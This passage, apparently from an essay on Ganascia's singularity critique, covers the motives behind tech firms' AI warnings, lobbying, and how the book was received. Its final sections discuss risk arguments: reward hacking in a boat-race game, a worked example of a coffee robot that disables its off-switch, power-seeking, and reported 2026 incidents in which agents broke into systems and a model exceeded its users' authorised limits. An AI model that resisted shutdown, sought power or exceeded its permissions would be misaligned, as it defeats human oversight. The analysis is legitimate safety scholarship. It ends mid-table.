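Ganascia attributes belief in the singularity to social causes, not religious ones. He told 20 Minutes that the idea's main supporters are engineers who reached powerful positions very young and felt that they were changing the world at dizzying speed. Their products are never finished. A company like Facebook keeps adjusting its service according to what users do and dislike, so the people in charge come to feel that technology develops by itself and not through their decisions. In his view, this predisposes them to believe in the singularity. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan suggests a simpler motive, the fear of death. He asks what the point of making billions is if you grow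 old and die like everyone else.

Geraci offers something closer to a test. If Jewish and Christian ideas make Apocalyptic AI attractive, people in a country with other traditions should tell different stories about robots, and he finds that they do in Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in both natural and manufactured things, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rites for them. Robots could be seen as part of an existing sacred world rather than as a way to bring about a new one. However, one country is a small sample, and Japan's experience with robots differed from America's in many other ways. The idea of the singularity has also since found support in Japan, where Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, has been predicting it since at least 2017.

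Explaining why people believe something can lower the value of their testimony, but it does not affect evidence that does not depend on that testimony. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and the arguments about whether research returns diminish, are no stronger or weaker if belief in the singularity has roots in Revelation. Disbelief can be explained in the same way. In 1950 Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful, and he suspected that it was connected with the wish to believe in human superiority. A believer in the singularity could likewise say that people accept Ganascia's denial of a machine will because it preserves something like the soul, but that would not refute Ganascia either.

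### Barthes and the Odyssey

Ganascia returned to the word "myth" in *Mythologies de l'IA* (2026), whose subtitle translates as "Ulysses and the perils of the digital". According to a summary on Fabula, a French literary studies website, he draws on the critic Roland Barthes to examine modern mythologies around AI, such as the fears that it lies, manipulates us or will take our jobs. He then compares the dangers of AI to those Ulysses meets on his way home in Homer's *Odyssey*. In his comparison, AI charms us and holds us captive as the nymph Calypso held Ulysses, turns us into pigs as the witch Circe did his men, and hypnotises us with the song of its sirens.

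In *Mythologies* (1957), Barthes used "myth" in an unusual sense, to mean a second message that an ordinary image or phrase carries on top of its plain one. His best-known example is a magazine cover that shows a young Black soldier in French uniform saluting. The plain message is that a soldier is saluting. The second is that France is a great empire whose subjects all serve it gladly, whatever their colour. The photograph may be genuine, but it makes the empire look like a fact of nature and hides the conquests that produced it. A headline about an AI that lies could work in a similar way. Its plain message is that a program produced false statements, but it also suggests a creature with intentions and draws attention away from the company that trained the program.

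Ganascia uses the Greek stories differently, without setting out to expose them. According to Fabula, they give him the distance to look at AI's supposed misdeeds afresh and with some humour, which leads into an ethical discussion of how people use AI well or badly. His ethics follow the philosopher Henri Bergson, who in 1932 contrasted a closed morality, which binds the members of a group to each other, with an open one that extends to all humanity. Ganascia recommends an open morality for an open society.

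In 2017, Ganascia used "myth" to mean a mistaken forecast that he wanted his readers to give up. By 2026 he uses it partly for a habit of speech to analyse and partly for an old story that can help people think about AI. The dangers have changed as well. Calypso, Circe and the Sirens offered sailors something pleasant and kept them from going home, which is closer to a worry about chatbots and social media than to one about a superintelligence seizing power over humanity at a fixed date. A myth in Barthes's sense can consist entirely of true statements, so a reader could accept that AI is surrounded by such myths and still expect a singularity.

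## Why would technology companies warn against what they build?

Some of the people who have warned most loudly about AI are also building it. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, little more than a year after his warning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Altman, another founder, had written in a blog post in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ganascia calls such people *pompiers pyromanes*, or arsonist firefighters, because they warn of a danger they are creating. Leroux and Larivée credit the idea to his 2017 book.

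Others now make the same accusation. Laurence Devillers, who also teaches at Sorbonne University, gave DirectIndustry an interview published as *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the warnings of Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions".

### Excess, publicity and political gain

Leroux and Larivée briefly mention three hypotheses from the book about why technology companies would warn against what they build. Ganascia's later remarks help to explain two of them.

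One explanation is dependence on *démesure*, a French word for excess that is close to the Greek *hubris*. If so, company leaders may mean what they say. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that Sam Altman, like many engineers at large digital companies, is fascinated by the machines and so thinks there are no limits to what they will do.

The book also suggests that companies gain publicity from these warnings. A company that says its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily capable.

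The other motive is political gain. In the interview, Ganascia compared Altman's talk of machines taking over to an expert telling the public that it knows nothing and should leave everything to him. Leroux and Larivée list companies here that include Google, Amazon, Netflix, Airbnb and Uber. The list is odd because Netflix and Airbnb are hardly known for warning about superintelligence, and OpenAI is missing.

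Leroux and Larivée add that companies risk little by warning of a singularity, because if none comes, nobody will complain and most people will be relieved. They compare this to the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. But programmers had spent years repairing the faulty date code, which is partly why so little went wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that the alarm was unfounded.

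### Power in private hands

Ganascia himself fears that the owners of the technology will take over decisions that belong to citizens and their governments. He told La Réserve Magazine that democratic states are tied to a territory and bound by strict rules, while the digital world gives power to forces that do not have to account for their actions. He was blunter in 2024, when he told Visionary Marketing that "Sam Altman, in fact, is the danger" and that Altman hides his intentions behind a smokescreen.

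Ganascia was just as harsh about Musk, who wants to put chips in people's brains so that they can keep up with machines. He said that Musk would then decide what is in our heads, and that this would be the worst dictatorship ever imagined. Neuralink, Musk's implant company, has so far used its devices mainly to read brain signals so that paralysed patients can control a computer. Ganascia doubts that an implant could add to human memory, because memory is spread through the brain and involves much more than storage. He told La Réserve Magazine that, even if it were possible, it would be so terrifying that we should do everything we can to avoid it. That is a reasonable response to an unlikely but terrible outcome, though people who fear superintelligence reason in much the same way.

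His later book, *Servitudes virtuelles* (Seuil, 2022), deals with dangers that already exist. In its announcement, the publisher explains that people no longer live in chains but are still not really free, because AI techniques manipulate the texts, images and sounds that shape their lives. Ganascia compares deception in an information society to counterfeit money. According to the announcement, he also criticises ethics committees, although he chaired one for five years. He thinks their recommendations mostly achieve nothing and sometimes echo outdated fears while avoiding obvious risks, such as close tracking and techniques for capturing the brain's desires.

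Events since then lend some support to his political fears. In a study for the French institute IFRI, Pajot (2025) describes a spectacular rise in the power of Silicon Valley's most radical figures after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In early 2025, Musk led a cost-cutting drive inside the American government while still running his companies, and his staff gained access to federal databases.

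But people can fear both the owners and the machines. Keep The Future Human, a campaign essay against building AGI, warns that AGI would probably concentrate power greater than that of nation states in a small number of hands. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the best-known call to pause AI development.

### The pause letter of March 2023

In that open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them. Ganascia was replying to this question when he said he had never seen a "non-human mind."

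This does not really answer the letter, which asked about minds that people might build later. The letter also asked about propaganda and job losses, neither of which requires a machine with a mind. One sentence in it could almost have come from Ganascia: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

Ganascia named Bengio, Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as signatories. Bengio and Musk signed, but Hinton did not. Cade Metz of The New York Times reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (May 2023) that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left Google. Ganascia may have been thinking of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety later that month, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Altman both signed that statement.

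Musk's signature is some of the best evidence for the charge. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the date on the letter, so he was asking the leading laboratories to stop for six months just as he was starting to compete with them.

### What each motive predicts

A single striking case does not show why a whole industry behaves as it does. The motives lead to different predictions, which can be compared with what companies have done.

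| Motive | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Excess | Leaders express the same fears in private and keep building | Private messages that dismiss the danger |
| Publicity | Warnings accompany launches and fundraising | Warnings that cost the speaker money |
| Political gain | Companies ask for rules in general but resist those that would bind them | Support for binding rules that fall mainly on themselves |

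Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some private emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 another founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected to a plan that could have let Musk become the dictator. The men were not writing for customers, which suggests that their fears were sincere. The emails also seem to fit the idea of excess, since each man trusted himself with a technology he thought too dangerous for his rivals.

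They also suggest a motive beyond the three that Leroux and Larivée report. Someone who believes that a competitor will build a dangerous machine anyway may prefer to build it first and more carefully. Unlike an arsonist, who can prevent a fire by not lighting it, a company that drops out of the race may change very little. This belief is convenient for a company, and the race speeds up when every company holds it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

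### Do warnings sell products?

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is a good early example of the publicity hypothesis. In February 2019 the company announced the language model but withheld the full version, saying that people could misuse it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers around the world reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The company's caution may have been sincere, but it brought far more attention than a routine release would have.

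More recently, critics have pointed to the stock market. *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*, a partisan opinion piece in The Daily Wire, asks readers to imagine a large AI company that will sell shares to the public in a few months. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also mentions OpenAI's interest in a share sale when he discusses its reckless testing. But he treats the sale as a possible additional motive, and thinks the people involved probably justified their actions by the far grander goal of creating a "digital God". His explanation is therefore closer to excess than to publicity.

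Frightening people is probably not a reliable way to sell AI, since many successful AI companies do the opposite. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, called this obsession "very religious". Nvidia earns more from the AI boom than almost any other company, and its head, Jensen Huang, has complained that talk of doom does a lot of damage. Warnings may attract some investors, but companies have other ways to do that.

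### What companies ask lawmakers for

The evidence for political gain is stronger, at least in OpenAI's case. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later Billy Perrigo of TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on European Commission documents. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that Europe's planned AI law should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, and the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them that way. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That summer OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws.

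This fits the hypothesis almost exactly, because OpenAI asked for regulation in general and resisted particular rules. A kinder explanation is that a company can want a good law and oppose a bad one. That would be easier to accept if OpenAI had more often supported laws that would have burdened it. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks.

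Other companies behaved differently. Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have applied to xAI. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. SB 53 is poor evidence for his accusation, since its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

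In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that suited the companies. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If the companies warned about their technology to keep control of their own supervision, this is the sort of result they would have wanted.

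But the accord may reflect Trump's position more than the companies', as he had rejected binding guardrails earlier in the month. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Even that request is ambiguous, because a national law could replace stricter state laws. Supporting a specific bill with penalties would be better evidence of OpenAI's good faith.

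### Warnings that cost something

Many of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, has argued for years that the field is pursuing the wrong goal. In 1951, long before there was an AI industry, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Academics can gain attention and research money from a warning, but commercial motives do not explain why they began warning about AI. In *AI Risks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier divides those who speak out into factions, only some of which are thinking about revenue.

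Leroux and Larivée argue that when scientists denounce the advance of technology, companies have an interest in joining in. The scientists may then be sincere while the companies use their concern. This is more plausible than saying that the companies invented the danger, but if it is right, exposing the companies' motives would not refute the scientists' reasons.

The charge is harder to apply to employees who issue warnings, who may be wrong about the danger but are not trying to sell a product. Many of them own shares that would lose value if development slowed. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,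 which argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. In July 2026 employees published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave an essay nearly the same title. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about human extinction, NDTV reported that he had left before his equity vested.

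Companies have also begun to accept some commercial setbacks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. In late September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, a Reuters article citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what its users had authorised. A day later Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it was a bad time for the company to be without a promised product.

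The shelved release counts against the idea that OpenAI's warnings are only publicity. It is weaker evidence that the company fears losing control of its machines, because a firm worried only about lawsuits might have made the same decision. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing that month. Business customers do not want software that exceeds its permissions, and a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were already investigating the company.

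The motives therefore seem to vary with the speaker. OpenAI's lobbying fits a motive of political gain, and its founders' emails fit a mix of excess and sincere fear. None of the three explains Hinton's or Kokotajlo's warnings very well.

### Interests on both sides

Even if Ganascia is right about every executive he accuses, their motives only make their warnings less credible, just as a myth's appeal makes its believers less credible. Those motives do not show that there is no danger. His metaphor of the firefighter who commits arson supports this objection, because the fire is real and the neighbours still need to put it out, even if they have good reason to distrust the firefighter.

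Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that large companies could also have a strong profit motive to promote scepticism, since playing down the danger could help them avoid regulation. He cited earlier campaigns by industries that sold tobacco, fossil fuels and hazardous chemicals. An American tobacco company wrote in a 1969 internal memo, "Doubt is our product." The aim was to keep the question open, since governments are slow to regulate a danger that experts seem to dispute. Baum expected this method to work well for superintelligence because the subject is very uncertain and companies could quote the many existing sceptics.

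Organised scepticism existed before Baum wrote. According to *Ultraintelligent Machines*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, gave its annual Luddite Award in 2016 to the scientists and celebrities who had raised the alarm about AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, written for the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) catalogue what they consider extreme rhetoric about AI. Huang, whose own company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, has said that fellow executives who ask governments for more rules have a conflict of interest.

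None of this shows that the sceptics are wrong or dishonest. Baum thought that most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 was honest debate, and Ganascia is an unlikely ally of the industry, since he wants citizens and states to have more control over technology companies. A lobbyist who wants less control over those companies could still quote his statement in The UNESCO Courier that machines "pose no existential threat to humanity".

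## How was the book received?

French reviewers in 2017 mostly welcomed *Le mythe de la singularité* as a sober answer to alarming predictions about AI, and they disputed almost nothing in it. A later satirist attacked Ganascia as a technocrat whose mild criticism makes AI easier to accept. By then, French-speaking researchers who take AI risk seriously were also publishing, but none seems to have answered the book directly.

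### A corrective to alarm

In spring 2017 Céline Henne reviewed Ganascia's book together with Laurence Devillers's *Des robots et des hommes* in Le Monde des Livres, Le Monde's book supplement. She presents the two computer scientists as opposing a wave of books about dangerous machines, and jokes that some readers would rather tremble at the coming end of Homo sapiens. That May the Belgian section of Amnesty International reprinted her review as a discussion topic for its local groups, under a title about the real dangers of AI.

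Ganascia argues that the prophecy is unfounded, while Devillers describes the machines she expects instead. Her book opens with a short story about friendly household robots that hold conversations, simulate emotions and make jokes. Her team works on such robots, and Henne reports that early versions have helped autistic children and people with Alzheimer's disease. Devillers worries that the robots will collect intimate data and that vulnerable people will grow too attached to them. She also asks whether the designer or the user is responsible for what a learning robot does.

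Henne repeats Ganascia's view that nothing in current research justifies expecting machines to become conscious and set their own goals. But she defines the singularity as the arrival of an AI that can improve itself, and a program could write better programs just because someone told it to. His argument therefore does not fully address the singularity as she defines it, and she does not mention this.

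She also reports Ganascia's argument that the prophecies relieve people of responsibility too easily, because a single scenario presented as inevitable leaves them nothing to decide. This is a good objection to Vinge, who argued that no country could stop the singularity, and to Kurzweil, who calls it our destiny. It works less well against people who ask for a pause or a new law, since they must think the outcome is still open.

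Both authors fear that talk of all-powerful machines distracts the public from existing problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about it, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly strong evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle whether the same talk takes up lawmakers' time or researchers' money.

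According to Henne, Ganascia accuses the large digital companies in his conclusion of *charité ensorcelée*, roughly "bewitched charity". By warning about AI, a company can present the technology as inevitable and itself as guiding it for everyone's good. He adds that these companies are taking over the state's work in security, biometrics and health, which they claim to do better and more cheaply. This part of the book is the closest to his later attacks on Altman and Musk.

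Yehezkel Ben-Ari was even warmer. On Le blog de Benari in July 2017, he called the book "a happy event" and a cold shower for pseudo-scientists. He went further than Ganascia by describing AI itself, along with its prophets, as a modern version of the monotheistic religions. Ganascia would be unlikely to agree, since he regards AI as a science.

### A brief mention among philosophers

The philosopher Gilbert Hottois also published a book in 2017, *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, and at least two reviewers interested in transhumanism wrote about him at length. Papon (2018) did so in *Les ressorts idéologiques du transhumanisme*, a review essay for the foresight journal Futuribles, and Deprez in *Humain, transhumain*, on the website La Vie des idées in January 2018.

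Deprez mentions Ganascia's book in one sentence, as an example of the more or less indignant or ironic correctives that followed the fashion for transhumanism. He then observes that philosophers had so far done little proper analysis of the movement. He does not claim that Ganascia's argument fails, but he evidently wanted that kind of analysis instead.

Hottois, who sympathises with transhumanism and wants philosophers to take its best ideas seriously, rejects the comparison with eschatology. He argues that transhumanists want improvement with no goal fixed in advance and no final stage, so they do not believe in an end of history. This could be true of the movement in general but not of Kurzweil, who gives a date for the singularity.

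Deprez is closer to Ganascia than to Hottois on this question. He asks how Kurzweil's forecast of immortal humans in 2045 differs from a religious prophecy, and asks the same about Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence could destroy humanity in the fairly near future. The comparison fits Kurzweil much better than Bostrom, who wrote his book largely to work out how to avoid the danger.

### An attack from critics of technology

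The harshest attack on Ganascia is *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, an anonymous satire from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that opposes new technologies and the institutions that promote them. The satire, written after *Servitudes virtuelles* came out in 2022, begins with a pun on Ganascia's name, since *ganache* is French for both a horse's lower jaw and a fool.

An acquaintance has asked the narrator to deal with Ganascia, complaining that Le Monde treats Ganascia as its reference author on AI and as the voice of science and moderation. The acquaintance calls Ganascia's work *critique d'accompagnement*, criticism that goes along with a development instead of resisting it. The narrator agrees. He accuses Ganascia of never reaching a conclusion so that he can never contradict himself, and guesses that Ganascia took up ethics to stay important after his technical work had led nowhere.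 The cover of *Servitudes virtuelles* shows a hammer breaking a smartphone, which the narrator sees as borrowing the themes of more radical critics to defuse them.

Much of this is abuse, some of it about Ganascia's looks. The narrator admits that what he knows of *Le mythe de la singularité* probably comes from an encyclopaedia entry or a newspaper article. By the last page he has ordered Ganascia's books but not yet collected them, so he never discusses Moore's law or the autonomy of machines.

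The reviewer says he would rather attack the technocrats who are working to make their own transhumanist prophecies come true, which suggests a better argument than the one he makes. A prophecy without any scientific basis can still have consequences if its believers have billions to spend on it, and a critic who shows only that it is unfounded may leave readers less worried about those people than they should be. Ganascia answers this objection by ending his book with the power of the companies, but a reader who remembers only the title could miss that.

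The satirist's accusation also resembles Ganascia's charge against the technology companies, since both concern who benefits from a statement rather than whether it is true. The satirist seems unaware that Ganascia, like him, has little faith in ethics committees.

The narrator adds that hard-line French transhumanists also look down on Ganascia, but he gives very little evidence for this. He cites a reading note by the treasurer of their association, which discussed Ganascia's novel about mind uploading among other fiction.

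### Readers who take AI risk seriously

A reader who fears a badly controlled superintelligence would probably object that Ganascia refutes Kurzweil but not Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The French translation of Bostrom's book came out in October 2017, some months after Ganascia's book, so French readers could buy the criticism before they could read Bostrom in French. Bostrom's French publisher, Dunod, advertises his book with a line from Le Monde about finding technical means to avoid the worst, so Le Monde gave space to both sides.

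The French-speaking authors most likely to have made this objection are Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who were researchers at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. Their 2019 book, *Le fabuleux chantier*, is about making AI "robustly beneficial". They do not appear to have written a reply to Ganascia, and their starting point differs from Bostrom's. According to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, they see an urgent need to deal with algorithms that already influence what people read and watch.

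In *The fabulous endeavor*, Hoang (2020) took as his main example YouTube's recommender system, which chooses the videos to suggest to each viewer. He called making such systems robustly beneficial both urgent and a huge technical challenge, and proposed breaking the task into smaller problems that researchers could solve more easily.

Hoang and Ganascia would agree that people should think less about sentient robots and more about technology already in use. They seem to disagree about the main difficulty. Ganascia is mainly concerned with who assigns a machine its objectives, while in Hoang's view even a well-intentioned company would struggle to make a powerful system serve its users well. Ganascia's denial that machines can have a will would not reassure Hoang, because this problem arises even with a recommender, which has no will in Ganascia's sense.

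### The use of the book in Québec

The fullest later use of the book is in a 2025 article by Philippe Leroux and Serge Larivée, then a doctoral student and a professor at the Université de Montréal. It appeared in *Ad Machina*, a journal of the Université du Québec à Chicoutimi. Leroux and Larivée treat the singularity as a case of pseudo-science, a subject Larivée had written about for years, including in a book on the paranormal.

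They write that all three parts of their article refer to Ganascia. Besides the claim that machines generate no knowledge and the possible motives for companies' warnings, they cite him for these points:

- Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and several others have each imagined a future in which AI is beyond human reach.
- An AI that creates ever more powerful AIs could also lead to the singularity.
- More than a hundred researchers protested against the Human Brain Project, a European plan to simulate a brain on a supercomputer.

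They cite the Human Brain Project as a sign that ideas from science fiction now attract research money. The example is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, protesters objected to the project's management, aims and cost, and neuroscientists can want to simulate a brain without believing in a singularity.

Leroux and Larivée add to the book's argument without criticising it. They argue that people believe in the singularity because many now put opinion above verifiable fact and social media keep showing users views they already hold. They also suggest that the public has become worse at abstract reasoning, citing a series of tests on English schoolchildren. The share who had mastered proportions fell from 20.35% in 1976 to 4.8% in 2006, and the share who understood how to control variables in an experiment fell from 23.8% in 1975 to 11.65% in 2007.

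These declines are large, but they are a poor explanation for belief in the singularity. The tests did not measure beliefs about AI, and the idea's best-known defenders, such as Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, were mathematicians and engineers who could reason about proportions.

Leroux and Larivée also differ from Ganascia on creativity. They hold that AI still cannot produce original, creative solutions, and that this will protect people whose jobs depend on abstract thought. Ganascia accepts that machines can create, so they use his book to support a more reassuring view of human abilities than the one he has defended in his articles and interviews.

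### Readers outside France and Québec

The four translations are the clearest sign that the book found readers in other languages. Hayakawa published the Japanese edition in 2017 under a title that doesn't mention the singularity and means roughly "it is time to tell the truth about artificial intelligence". Translations show that foreign publishers expected to sell the book, but not how many people read it or what they thought of it.

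Sorbonne University's centre for AI does not list English among the book's languages. Ben-Ari reviewed the book in English, but he is a scientist working in France. English speakers can more easily find the argument in Ganascia's article for The UNESCO Courier, which leaves out much of what reviewers describe in the book.

The record that Ganascia deposited in the HAL archive has 1,095 views, but this is not much help in judging the book's reception because the record doesn't include the text. There is little sign that the book has shaped the English-language debate about an intelligence explosion, where Walsh and Thorstad made comparable objections in papers that their opponents could read and answer.

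## Does the critique answer risk arguments that need no singularity?

Much of the English-language debate about AI risk has moved away from the singularity. Many people now argue that AI could do enormous harm without runaway growth, machine consciousness or any fixed date. Some fear that machines will pursue badly specified goals, or that machines able to plan will seek power. Others expect people to gradually lose influence over their own institutions, or to use AI as a weapon against each other.

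Ganascia's objections to Kurzweil do not answer most of these arguments. His denial that machines have a will weakens them less than one might expect, because they concern what machines do, whether or not the machines want anything. A better reply is that people can keep such machines under control, but other writers have defended this more fully than he has.

### The robot that has to stay switched on

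Goal misspecification happens when the objective that people give a machine leaves out something they care about. Stuart Russell explains it with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. In December 2016, a few months before Ganascia's book came out, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. They had rewarded it for its score, and the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles. The boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

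A toy boat in a lagoon is harmless, so the argument for serious danger also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that capable planners with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It cannot do so once switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

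The argument has four premises:

1. People give a capable machine an objective that omits something they care about.
2. The machine selects its actions by working out which ones best serve the objective.
3. For most objectives, staying in operation and gaining resources improve the chances of success.
4. The machine can recognise this and act on it even when people resist.

Suppose the coffee robot compares two plans. If it goes straight to the café, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so it succeeds 90% of the time. If it disables its switch first, it loses a little time but succeeds 98% of the time. A robot whose only objective is to deliver the coffee will disable the switch. This choice follows from the two success rates and requires no wish to survive.

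Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that there was no need to worry about a machine stopping for no reason or taking its passenger somewhere that does not match the objective it was given. But the coffee robot keeps to its objective too closely. Ganascia finds it reassuring that machines stay subject to the objectives people assign them, but Russell starts from the same assumption and considers what happens if the objective is wrong.

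Of the four premises, Ganascia has most reason to dispute the second, since he denies that a computer is an agent in the philosophical sense. But the premise requires only that a machine weigh consequences, which his own team programs machines to do in its work on computational ethics. The third premise is about which plans work, and it would be equally true of a human planner. He can hardly reject the fourth by arguing that machines' abilities are limited, because he accepts that they may outperform people at every cognitive task.

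Russell's proposed remedy does not involve a will either. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues considered a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Say there is an 80% chance that its planned action is worth 10 to the owner and a 20% chance that it does 20 worth of damage. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it first lets the owner switch it off in the bad case, the expected value is:

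0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The uncertain robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing from the owner's judgement, and does worse if the owner might switch it off by mistake. The remedy works only if the owner usually judges well and engineers can build in the right kind of uncertainty, which is hard in a large neural network.

Philosophers have found a weakness in the third premise that Ganascia does not mention. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves nine others within reach, a machine whose goal ranks the ten outcomes at random has a nine in ten chance of preferring to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved more general results of this kind, but engineers do not choose goals at random. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that even random goals support only part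 of Bostrom's list. Machines with such goals would be more likely to keep their options open and retain their present goals, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that instrumental convergence at best weakly supports the idea that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

Omohundro and Bostrom had both published versions of the instrumental convergence argument well before 2017. Leroux and Larivée cite Ganascia's book in connection with Bostrom, but neither their review nor those by Henne and Ben-Ari mention any discussion of the argument in it. Reviews omit most of what a book contains, so this is only weak evidence that the book leaves the argument out, and it would be unfair to say that Ganascia ignored it. His later article in The UNESCO Courier and his 2024 interview do not answer the argument.

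### Planning without a will

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most careful version of the power-seeking argument for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts less weight than earlier writers on machines that rapidly improve themselves, and he does not assume that one machine comes to rule the world. He considers systems with three properties:

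- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.
- They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Their model is good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people.

He counts a system as a planner if it behaves enough like one for people to predict its behaviour on that basis, whatever goes on inside. By this standard, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a planner, and so are some self-driving cars, but a thermostat is not. AlphaGo does not meet the last condition, though, because it models only the Go board.

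Carlsmith also separates harmful mistakes from attempts to gain power. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could badly hurt people, but they could also notice the fault and correct it. The system would be much more dangerous if it took over extra computers to improve its calculations, or stopped people from removing it.

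A common objection is that people seek power because evolution shaped them to compete, and machines have no such history. Ganascia's comparison of a calculator with an animal suggests the same. Carlsmith replies that power is useful for achieving almost any objective, so a planner could seek it without an inherited drive. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek. The programs learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although the researchers rewarded them only for hiding or finding. This is modest evidence, since no one had tried to train the programs to avoid that behavior.

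Another objection is that most people do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith answers that most people would not try to found a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power someone seeks depends partly on how easy it is to get, and a very capable machine might find it easy. He allows that training could produce systems that never consider plans to gain power, which he says would be very good news.

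### What changes in Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, but they show where an objection would have to apply.

| Premise, by 2070 | Estimate | If machines have no will |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | No change, because the definition does not require a will |
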